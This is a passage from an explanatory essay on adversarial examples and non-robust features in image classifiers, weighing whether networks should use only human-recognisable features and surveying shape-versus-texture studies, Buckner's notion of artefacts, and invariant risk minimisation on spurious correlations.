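Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "fundamentally human phenomenon" because people draw the line between robust and non-robust features. The attacker may make only changes that people consider too small to matter, and the labels don't indicate which changes those are. For a classifier, ears and a tail are no more natural than any other equally predictive pattern. An animal that could see the stripe in the cat's fur might conclude that the attacker had changed the picture, not that the network had misclassified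 it.

An explanation of an ordinary network that mentions only features people can see, such as ears and tails, will be easy to follow but will leave out part of what the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that making networks both robust and interpretable requires building human preferences into their training.

### Some attacks do exploit bugs

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran showed that the older view was right about some attacks. Nakkiran designed an attack to minimise the sum of two penalties:

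penalty on the wrong label, for the network under attack + average penalty on the right label, for ten other networks

The other networks had the same design and training data but different random starting values. A successful change had to fool the first network while leaving the others correct, so it couldn't work by altering a pattern they all used. These changes fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8%. The standard attack fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time.

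Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the new attack. This time the second network learned only the visible rule, scoring 2.5% on the true labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. Even the standard attack gave a less one-sided result than Ilyas and colleagues had found. When the attack was limited in how much it could change each pixel, the second network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on what people can see. When the limit was on the total size of the change, the scores were 33.2% and 27.3%. How much a network relies on the hidden patterns rather than the visible ones therefore depends on details of the attack.

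Nakkiran also built a task in which overfitting alone produced the weakness. Each picture was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% were mislabelled. A simple rule can separate black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white). But a network trained until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. When Nakkiran stopped the training before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

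Engstrom and colleagues replied that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because attackers could still exploit the useful but fragile features. This claim is weaker than the title of their original paper, and the evidence for it is good. They said they had never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the data alone cause them.

Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common each kind of attack is. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different starting values and measured how much an attack on the original network changed the copies' output. If the output moved less than a tenth as far as it typically does between ordinary pictures of the two classes, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of the original network. By this measure, quirks accounted for 64.3% of successful attacks when each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range, 14.5% at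 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The one-tenth cutoff is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a spectrum. But weak attacks seem to rely heavily on bugs, while stronger ones mostly alter features that several networks share.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* is a training method that favours networks whose performance changes little when their internal numbers change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at the weakest attack from 64.3% to 27.8%. It did not make the shared features harder to alter, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled the change an attacker needed.

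### Problems with the definition

In the random-target experiment, the new network could have learned partly from faint traces of robust features. An attack that pushes a dog towards "frog" might make it very slightly greener, in a way that would be a robust clue if it were stronger. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a simple linear model on the altered pictures, using only ten provably robust features. After training with random targets, the model scored 23.5% on normal pictures, so some of the 63.3% probably came from robust features. After training with fixed targets, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The fixed-target result of 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

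Goh's other comment shows that the definition of a non-robust feature covers two different things. The first is a combination of many clues that are nearly useless individually but together predict the label well, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second is a robust, predictive feature mixed with a fragile one that predicts nothing.

The cats and dogs example can illustrate contamination. If ear shape, which has a usefulness of 0.6, is mixed with an equal amount of faint random speckle that an attacker can shift by 2, the rescaled mixture has a usefulness of about 0.42 and a worst-case usefulness of about −1.0, so it counts as a useful non-robust feature. But all of its usefulness comes from the ears, and a network could drop the speckle and lose nothing. The definition doesn't separate this case from the faint clues, but the fixed-target experiment does. If the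 attacks had only altered speckle, the second network would have learned to connect ears with the wrong animal and would have failed the test. Nakkiran objects more broadly that every dataset has non-robust features under this definition, so finding them in CIFAR-10 reveals nothing special about it.

Another comment in *Distill* pointed out that tiny worst-case alterations are one kind of distribution shift among many. Training a network to withstand such alterations can make it worse at handling other shifts, such as fog. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that networks should withstand much more than tiny alterations. They also welcomed the comment's evidence that networks can learn to classify pictures from high-frequency detail alone, which looks meaningless to people.

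### What the hidden patterns are

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested how much information these patterns hold by learning from them with other methods. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones, both extracted from networks trained on labels. They then trained new networks on each version in four ways. One used labels, and the other three did not: recognising altered copies of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached with the original pictures.

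With ordinary training, the two versions were almost equally useful. Across all four methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. The gap was wider on a second image dataset. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method rather than "real" features.

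The experiment shows that the hidden patterns are much less versatile than visible ones. They may still be useful for classification, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues claimed. For example, a pattern can be a reliable sign of a frog and still not help fill in a missing patch of a picture.

Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the supposedly robust pictures were not very robust against a stronger attack, which they took as a sign that the data are not the only source of the weakness. Crawford and colleagues saw the same drop but attributed it to the data. Most successful attacks on such a network, at 8/255, altered features that its copies shared, so the "robust" pictures must still have contained patterns that a new network could use in a fragile way.

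Springer and colleagues proposed that many non-robust features, the predictive patterns people cannot see, are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, and not separate oddities of the dataset. To test this, they trained networks on altered pictures with fixed wrong labels, then measured their accuracy on pictures that should have contained only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been below chance. It was between 21.8% and 24.4% on nine-class ImageNet, about twice the chance rate, but barely above chance on CIFAR-10. The result supports some overlap between robust and non-robust features, at least on ImageNet, but doesn't show that most non-robust features are parts of recognisable things.

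Another possible explanation for the weakness is the way networks store features. In *superposition*, a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. The network can represent each feature as a direction, but that many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once, because the network can learn to ignore small activations.

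Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that attackers exploit this overlap between feature directions. Suppose the direction for "frog skin" overlaps by 0.1 with the direction for each of 50 other features. An attacker who raises each of those 50 features by a barely detectable 0.1 raises "frog skin" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although the picture contains nothing like frog skin.

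Gorton and Lewis studied superposition, the packing of many features into fewer dimensions, in small artificial networks with up to 100 features in 20 dimensions. They found that more superposition generally made a network easier to attack, and that adversarial training reduced it. The evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can yet measure or adjust its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used a second network to try to separate the packed features, and it did this more accurately for the more robust versions of ResNet18. A strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as an ordinary picture did. They accept that there may be other causes.

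They also propose that a new network can learn something true from the mislabelled pictures because the attacks contain overlapping combinations of useful features. They did not test this explanation, which would need to account for why what the network learns carries over to networks with different designs, since those might combine their features differently.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, so superposition falls. Elimadi used the same kind of artificial network but chose in advance which 30 features were robust and which 70 were not. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four settings tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them.

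The match is less impressive than it looks, because the networks had to reproduce their inputs and had no labels to predict. "Non-robust" could therefore only mean "faint". Elimadi made the non-robust features 30 times fainter than the others, so an attack could easily overwhelm them. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that it operates in networks trained on photographs.

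Hidden patterns can also cause mistakes without an attacker. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 10.0% of them, and only the adversarially trained one was right on 4.3%. In this second group, removing the finest detail from the photographs corrected 31.8% of the ordinary network's mistakes. Some of these may have been borderline cases that almost any change to the photograph would have corrected.

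Zhang and colleagues then moved the fine detail from these photographs onto others that both networks had classified correctly. The original mistake recurred only 0.17% of the time, so the detail is not misleading in itself. Trimming 2% from the edges of every photograph removed about a third of the photographs from the group and added about as many new ones. They concluded that the problem comes from the combination of model and data, and this fits most of the other evidence. A pattern can be present in the pictures and still be fragile only because of how a particular network processes it.

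### Whether a model should use them

Knowing where a pattern comes from doesn't tell a hospital whether its network should use it. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five kinds of medical image. Networks trained on the altered images did much better than chance on all five. For pneumonia in chest X-rays, the score was 81.6%, where guessing would give 50%. (Random targets leave Goh's loophole open, so robust clues may have contributed.)

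They also measured how discouraging these features through adversarial training affects performance. On images of tissue samples, an ordinary network scored 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. When the researchers degraded the images with blur, noise, compression and similar changes, the ordinary network scored 24.9% and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. Retinal scans showed the same pattern, but on degraded pneumonia images the adversarially trained network did not outperform the ordinary one. All these changes were artificial and the images were very small, so a real change of scanner might have a different effect.

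Mouton and colleagues give no general answer on whether networks should use non-robust features. They advise avoiding them where conditions may change and where safety and interpretation matter most, and keeping them where accuracy under familiar conditions is the only goal. A laboratory that always prepares and photographs its samples in the same way might reasonably want the extra 12 points, or it might refuse them because a doctor can't check a diagnosis that rests on a pattern nobody can see. Mouton and colleagues note that nobody knows which option clinicians would prefer. The laboratory can learn the size of the trade-off from the experiments, but it has to decide for itself how much a checkable diagnosis is worth.

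Whether a pattern is a bug can depend on whether an attacker is present, even when the data are the same. Suppose one network sorts a museum's old photographs and another blocks banned pictures on a website, and both rely on the same faint texture. Nobody gains by fooling the museum's network, so relying on the texture only makes it more accurate. But the website's users have a motive to alter the texture to get their pictures through, so relying on it there is a security flaw.

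Tracing a weakness to the model also doesn't settle whether it is a defect. A new network learns nothing about real pictures from quirks like those Nakkiran exploited, so removing the quirk itself loses no accuracy. But if Gorton and Lewis are right, superposition makes networks easier to attack while letting them represent far more features than they otherwise could, so somebody who wanted a capable network might knowingly accept the weakness.

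Much of the dispute over the word "feature" mixes these two questions. When Ilyas and colleagues call a pattern a feature, they mean that it predicts the label. Li and colleagues also require a "real" feature to be useful under many training methods, as they assume the features people use would be. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested a further category, artefacts, for some of these patterns. They could all agree on every measurement and still disagree about which patterns a network ought to use. This is because Li and colleagues' standard is based on human vision, and no experiment on CIFAR-10 can show that a network should see as people do.

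## Should a model use only the features a person would use?

Many researchers think a network should see roughly as people do. Bell and Wang examined 287 machine-learning papers on bad correlations, and 53 of them objected to a correlation because a person doing the same task would not use it. This was the least common of the four main objections. The most common, in 126 papers, was that a correlation fails on new data.

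### Why trust human concepts?

The philosopher W. V. Quine, who answered the grue puzzle by appealing to natural kinds, also explained why people should trust their sense of which things are alike. In "Natural Kinds" (quoted in the Evolving Thoughts blog post *Evolution Quotes*, 2012), he calls this sense an animal endowment and says it is presumably a product of natural selection where it matches nature's regularities well enough to produce successful predictions. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, applies this to emeralds. Green things look alike to people because noticing them helped their ancestors survive, and noticing grue things would not have.

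On this view, a feature that people find natural has a much longer record of success than a pattern that a network found in thousands of photographs. That is a reason to be suspicious of a network that sorts pictures by something no person would notice.

Quine, however, expected science to replace people's inborn sense of similarity, bit by bit, with groupings that predict better. For example, people once classed whales with fish, but biologists now class them with cows. The evolutionary argument is also weakest for the tasks where people most want help from machines. Buckner sees little reason to think that evolution prepared the human mind for protein folding or climate science, and the same applies to reading X-rays.

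Another argument for human concepts is that they let people check a model's work, as a doctor can when a diagnosis rests on a visible shadow in the lung. Scientists also want explanations they can follow. Buckner doubts that an explanation based on patterns people can't see would ever make them feel they understood something, but points out that this feeling is only one of the things that make an explanation good. Others are precision, factual accuracy and a good fit with existing theory, and an explanation could have all of these without being easy to grasp.

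### Shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known comparison of image recognition by humans and by convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common design for the task. The researchers made images with conflicting shapes and textures by using software that repaints one picture in the style of another. One image had a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, and ResNet-50, a standard CNN, labelled it an Indian elephant with 64% confidence.

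They made 1,280 such images from 16 everyday categories and showed them to people and to four networks. Each person saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, then clicked on one of 16 icons. Participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

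Training had not required the networks to learn much about shape. In the same study, a network that processed each patch of 9 by 9 pixels separately still had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The researchers then restyled each ImageNet photograph to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81% of the time in the conflict test.

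This network was also more robust to nearly every distortion tested, except blurring. It was less accurate on ordinary photographs, scoring 60.2% compared with the standard network's 76.1%. Training on both sets of pictures and then on ordinary ones alone eliminated this gap, raising accuracy to 76.7%.

In their later work on shortcuts, Geirhos and colleagues used the finding as a standard for models, writing that a rule that ignores shape and relies only on texture fails to capture object recognition as it is understood for human vision. Bell and Wang quote this as a clear case of judging a model by its likeness to people. But shape also survives distortion, as the 2018 experiments showed, and that is a different reason to prefer it. An engineer who prefers shape for that reason would treat human vision only as a source of good ideas, and would also use a feature that people don't if it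 survived distortion just as well.

Even the link between shape and robustness is uncertain. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies which found that training on repainted pictures can improve robustness whether or not it makes a network favour shape. The studies also found that a preference for shape or texture does not reliably predict how well a network handles new data.

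### Was there a texture bias?

Burgert and colleagues also dispute the original finding. They identify three problems with the conflict test:

- The "textures" contained other clues, including colour and pieces of outline. For man-made objects, the original researchers had often used pictures of many copies of the object, so the texture for "bottle" was a crowd of bottles.
- The texture covered the background as well as the object, which gave it more of the picture than the shape had.
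- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They add that a forced choice shows which of two clues a network follows when the clues conflict, but not how badly it would do without one of them. So they removed one kind of information at a time and measured the drop in accuracy. They took 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt the shape of smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds each and answered by choosing a written name instead of an icon.

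The table gives accuracy as a share of the same viewer's accuracy on unaltered pictures. CLIP is a network trained on pictures paired with text.

| Viewer | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
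| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks relied mainly on the shape of small parts, not on texture. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks because the treatments were not equally severe. By their own measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in a picture, while smoothing with almost the same settings left about 52% of the texture. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because the shuffle was more severe.

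Comparing people with networks is safer, since they all saw the same pictures. With smoothing, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, so this network depended on texture more than people do, though it depended even more on local shape. Better training shrank the difference without changing the network's design, and CLIP came close to the human results in every column, so the difference is not built into image networks.

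The same researchers then trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of picture, including overhead photographs of land and medical images. Smoothing the texture did much more damage on the overhead photographs than on everyday ones, and so did removing colour on most of the medical datasets. This makes sense, because a wheat field has no characteristic outline, and the colour of a stained tissue sample can be part of the diagnosis. It would be a mistake to make networks rely mainly on shape for either task just because people do when they look at cats and boats.

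### People as judges of features

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) asked people to judge a model's features one at a time. They started from an adversarially trained network and selected the internal features that mattered most for each class. For each feature, annotators saw the photographs that activated it most strongly, with heatmaps marking the areas responsible. They labelled the feature "core" if the marked area was part of the object the class is named after, and "spurious" if it was another object or the background. For example, flowers often appear in ImageNet's photographs of insects, and Bell and Wang report that Singla and Feizi treat them as spurious because a flower is not part of an insect.

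Calling an insect's body a core feature and the flower it sits on context is a judgement about what an insect is, not about how people recognise one. Someone who glimpses a blurred yellow and black shape on a flower will probably guess it is a bee, partly because of the flower. People use context all the time, so a network that used only core features would be less like a person in this respect.

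A heatmap also shows the annotator which part of an image a network responds to, but not which pattern in that part. A highlight over a cat's face looks acceptable even if the network is responding to a pattern in the fur that nobody can see. Singla and Feizi reduced this problem by starting from an adversarially trained network, but as a result the annotators' verdicts reveal little about the invisible patterns that an ordinary network uses.

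Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) went further in *Sparse Feature Circuits* and deleted the features that a person rejected. They trained a classifier, built on a language model, to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. In the training data all the nurses were women and all the professors were men, so gender predicted the answer as well as profession did. The researchers used a second network to split the model's internal activity into separate features, and picked out those that most influenced the classifier. A person then read the text that activated each feature, decided whether the feature concerned gender or profession, and switched off the gender features. Afterwards the classifier relied much less on gender. The researchers used biographies of male nurses and female professors to test the repair, but did not need them to make it.

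In both studies, the standard was whether a person who examines a feature would approve of it for the task, which can be very different from whether people use the feature themselves. People often guess that a nurse is a woman, for example. Bell and Wang note that developers may want a system that works differently from people to avoid human bias.

Whether a person approves of a feature depends on what they take the task to be. Bell and Wang illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of somebody posing with a fish they have caught, labelled "tench", a freshwater fish. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but not "angler" or "person", so "tench" is the only correct answer and only the fish counts as relevant. A network that recognised a tench by the hands holding it would be relying on a spurious feature. If ImageNet had a class called "angler" instead of "tench",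 an annotator looking at the same photograph would call the hands core and might call the fish spurious.

### What experts miss

An expert can also reject a feature, or never think to look for it, because nobody has yet learned that it matters. For example, radiologists use a standard scale to grade the severity of osteoarthritis, a joint disease, in knee X-rays. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade might not capture a source of pain inside the knee.

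Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Earlier systems had mostly learned to reproduce the radiologist's severity grade, but this team trained a network to predict the patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's predictions for 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The racial and economic diversity of the patients in the training data was important to this result.

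The percentages don't identify what the network found or prove that all of it was joint damage, because a network that could tell a patient's race from an X-ray would narrow the gap too. Still, the result is good evidence that knee X-rays contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out. A network limited to the features radiologists use could not have found this information. Doctors would then have had more reason to think the pain came from somewhere else, and since severity affects who is offered a knee replacement, some patients might have missed out on treatment.

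This case also shows that a feature no expert recognises can be checked against evidence that does not depend on expert opinion. Here, the researchers had the patients' own reports of pain as well as the radiologists' opinions. If the only labels are the experts' judgments, a network that disagrees with the experts will look wrong even when it is right.

Another reason not to insist on human features is that we may want models to exceed human ability. Buckner's main example is protein folding, the way a chain of amino acids takes its final shape. Models based on principles scientists could understand predicted these shapes with limited accuracy. When DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered the field's regular competition, in 2018, it beat the best of these models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that networks succeed at such tasks by detecting complex patterns spread along the whole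 chain, which people can't take in.

### Which people?

Even a developer who wanted a humanlike model would have to decide which humans it should resemble. Bell and Wang point out that most psychological research comes from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cite a 2010 review by Joseph Henrich and colleagues, which found that some important results about visual perception changed substantially when researchers repeated the experiments in other societies. Human vision may still have universal features, but this variation makes them harder to identify. A test on twenty people, like Burgert and colleagues', can't show whether a habit is universal or local.

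The answer also depends on how long people look, because a person given a minute might use different features and classify a picture differently. Both studies of shape and texture showed each picture for less than a third of a second, to make the comparison with networks fairer. Buckner describes an experiment in which researchers altered pictures, including one of a cat that came to look like a dog, so that people under time pressure misclassified them much as networks misclassify adversarial examples.

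Some researchers want a model to give the same answers as people and to reach them in a human way. Bell and Wang reply that nobody has a complete account of how people reach their answers. A brain and a computer obviously differ in their cells and circuits, and comparing them at the level of thought requires a settled list of the steps in human thinking. Without that list, a critic can describe almost any procedure as humanlike or as spurious.

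### Artefacts

So accepting only features that people recognize is too strict if it excludes whatever the network found in the knee X-rays. Accepting every predictive pattern would be too lenient, since that would include the hospital's signature on a chest X-ray. Buckner proposes a position in between.

Buckner argues that people discussing adversarial examples have assumed that a pattern must be either *signal*, a real property of the thing under study, or *noise*, a random quirk of the sample. Engineers who process signals recognise a third category, *artefacts*, which arise from the way an instrument or method interacts with the world. Like signal, an artefact can help with prediction, but the investigator may not want to track it.

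Lens flare, for example, produces bright discs and streaks in a photograph taken towards the sun. These carry real information about where the light is and how strong it is, but they are not objects in the sky, and their appearance depends as much on the lens as on the sun. Photographers know how flares arise, so they do not mistake them for part of the scene.

Human perception produces artefacts too. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering between the trees on a favourite cycling route through a forest would set off a visual migraine, a jagged shimmering arc that spreads across the field of view. This happened nowhere else during that time, so the arc perfectly predicted that Buckner was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

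A mathematical example, the *Gibbs phenomenon*, is closer to what might happen inside a network. Suppose a signal jumps back and forth between −1 and +1. Engineers can approximate it by adding up smooth waves:

(4/π) × [sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …]

With more waves, the sum gets closer to the signal almost everywhere. But just beside each jump it overshoots, reaching about 1.18 where the signal is 1. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower and pushes it closer to the jump, but no finite number of waves removes it. The overshoot is very useful for locating the jump, but it makes the signal look higher than it is. Somebody timing heartbeats from an electrical recording could use it, but somebody measuring their voltage would get the wrong number.

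Buckner thinks the invisible patterns in image networks could include artefacts like these, but warns against assuming they are artefacts just because people can't see them. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, but many animals and a few people, called *tetrachromats*, have four. A patch of plumage that looks dull to most people may look vivid to a tetrachromat bird, and a biologist who ignored the difference might fail to understand the bird's mating display. For the biologist's purposes, the extra colours are real features of the plumage. Visibility to humans is therefore a poor test for artefacts, because people can see some artefacts, such as lens flares, and miss real features such as these colours.

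### Buckner's three remedies

Buckner suggests three ways to find out which of a network's features are artefacts.

One approach is to classify the features and find out what causes each kind. This worked for early image-generating networks, which produced pictures with a faint checkerboard pattern. Researchers traced the pattern to the step size in one of the network's operations, and could then reduce or remove it. For image classifiers, Buckner uses Goh's two kinds of non-robust feature, and suggests that scientists might keep the combinations of faint clues but have little reason to keep the mixtures of useful and useless features.

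Another is *triangulation*, which Buckner borrows from sociology. Sociologists have no perfectly reliable survey method, so they ask the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if it keeps coming up. Researchers could likewise train networks of many designs on the same data and see which features recur. Li and colleagues' comparison of four training methods was in effect a test of this kind, and visible features passed it much more easily than invisible ones. Buckner admits that researchers won't know which design choices to vary until they know which ones produce which artefacts. Varying the design also can't rule out problems in the shared data, because networks trained on the same X-rays can all learn to recognise the hospital.

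The last test is *intervention*. If a feature is real, changing it should change something else. Migraine medicine might remove the shimmering arc, but it wouldn't change the forest. If biologists could make a protein fold in a way they chose by altering the patterns a network detects in it, that would be strong evidence that the patterns are not mere artefacts. Buckner doesn't require every feature to pass this test, because scientists in some fields can't intervene on what they study and have to rely on patterns that hold across many situations.

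Buckner concedes that whether something counts as an artefact can depend on the purpose of the investigation, and doesn't claim that these remedies settle which features a model should use without anyone having to say what the model is for. For example, the director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares to suggest a dazzling future, so in that film they were part of what the picture was meant to convey.

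The remedies depend on purpose to different degrees. People with opposite aims should agree on what causes a feature and whether it turns up under many training methods, because these are factual questions. But the answers don't determine whether to keep the feature. An artist who likes the checkerboard can accept that the step size explains it and still want to keep it. Intervention depends on a purpose from the start, because Buckner justifies it by saying that scientists usually want to control what they study, and someone who only wants a forecast doesn't need control.

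Using the remedies, investigators could establish where the hospital's signature on the chest X-rays comes from, and that changing it would not make anybody ill or well. These facts are reason enough for a doctor diagnosing one patient to reject a network that relies on the signature. But a researcher estimating how many unlabelled scans from the same two hospitals show pneumonia could accept the same facts and still use the signature.

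## Is a correlation a defect if it fails under new conditions?

Many researchers would reject the hospital's signature because it stops predicting pneumonia at a new hospital. Their test allows a model to use any correlation that keeps holding when conditions change, even one that people couldn't see or wouldn't think of using. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious if people don't expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

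### Cows on grass, birds on water

The usual illustration is a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, so the network can label most of them correctly from the ground alone. It then mistakes a cow on a beach for a camel. Arjovsky and colleagues offered this as a thought experiment, citing real failures that Beery, Van Horn and Perona had documented in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018).

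Beery and colleagues gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one photograph of a cow at the seaside, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal. For another seaside photograph, the closest label was "mammal".

Their main experiment used *camera traps*, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals automatically. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those places and on pictures from nine new places. The network misidentified 19.1% of the animals at the familiar places and 41.0% at the new ones. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.1% and 19.6%, but the rate at the new places was still more than double. The scenery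 therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The lighting, the camera and the angle also vary between places.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a test that varied only the background, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of land or water. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on new pictures with the same mix, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Researchers now use this dataset, *Waterbirds*, as a standard benchmark, and call the lower figure *worst-group accuracy*.

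Sagawa and colleagues then trained a network to reduce its loss on whichever combination it was handling worst, while penalising large weights. It scored 84.6% on its worst combination and still averaged 96.6%, but the method required someone to identify the four combinations before training.

### A rule that stays the same

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could find stable correlations without anyone naming the unstable ones. They explained the idea with three quantities:

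X₁ = random variation, with variance s

Y = X₁ + noise, with variance s

X₂ = Y + noise, with variance 1

The aim is to predict Y. X₁ helps cause Y, and Y helps cause X₂. For example, Y could be the level of a river, X₁ the rainfall upstream, and X₂ the reading on a gauge, all measured as differences from their averages. The variance s depends on the environment and is, say, 1 in a calm season and 10 in a stormy one.

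The best prediction from rainfall alone is always Y = X₁, whatever the season. The best prediction from both clues is

predicted Y = [1/(s + 1)] × X₁ + [s/(s + 1)] × X₂

The more reliable clue gets more weight. When s is 1, rainfall and the gauge are equally reliable, so each gets a weight of ½. When s is 10, rainfall is much less reliable, so its weight falls to 1/11 and the gauge's rises to 10/11. Arjovsky and colleagues call the rainfall rule *invariant* because it is the same in every environment. They call the correlations behind the other rule spurious because its weights change.

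But changing weights don't necessarily make a rule fail. This table shows the average squared error when somebody works out a rule in one season and uses it in either:

| Rule | Error when s = 1 | Error when s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall alone | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Both clues, weights from s = 1 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Both clues, weights from s = 10 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Using both rainfall and the gauge gives better predictions in both seasons than using rainfall alone, even with weights fitted to the other season. The argument for ignoring the gauge depends on something going wrong with the gauge itself. Arjovsky and colleagues allow a new environment to replace X₂, the gauge reading, with anything, such as a constant value of one million. The rule with equal weights would then predict a river level of about half a million, while the rainfall rule would work as before. If every such replacement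 is possible, only the rainfall rule has a limit on its worst error. This is a good reason to check whether the gauge is broken, but few people would ignore a gauge that works.

Their method based on this idea, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), needs training data sorted by environment. It penalises a network unless the same final step, from internal features to prediction, is the best one in every environment. IRM would penalise a network that used the river gauge, because the best weight for the gauge differs between seasons.

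"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests its training method, IRM, on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network had to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but the researchers had reversed a quarter of the labels, so a network that used only shape could score at most 75%. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Standard training scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test, while IRM scored 70.8% and 66.9%. If colour had matched the label as often in the test as in training, the standard network would have been much more accurate than the IRM network.

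IRM has been less successful on more realistic data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four inventors, compared methods for coping with new environments on seven datasets and found that carefully tuned standard training matched the best of them. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports results on PACS, which tests whether a network can recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches. IRM reached 81.1% accuracy and standard training 83.8%, though several newer methods scored above 85%. A rule that is stable across the training environments isn't always the best one elsewhere. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple case where IRM selects an invariant rule that does worse in new environments.

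### Changing one thing in the input

Engineers can also stress-test a model without waiting for a new environment, by altering a single example and seeing whether the model's answer changes. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes *invariance tests*, which change something that shouldn't affect the answer, from *sensitivity tests*, which make the smallest change that should reverse it. A model needs to pass both, because one that called every restaurant review positive would pass any invariance test.

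Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned the invariance test into a definition. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, such as the type of cuisine in a restaurant review. Let X(z) be the review as it would have been if Z had the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

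f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

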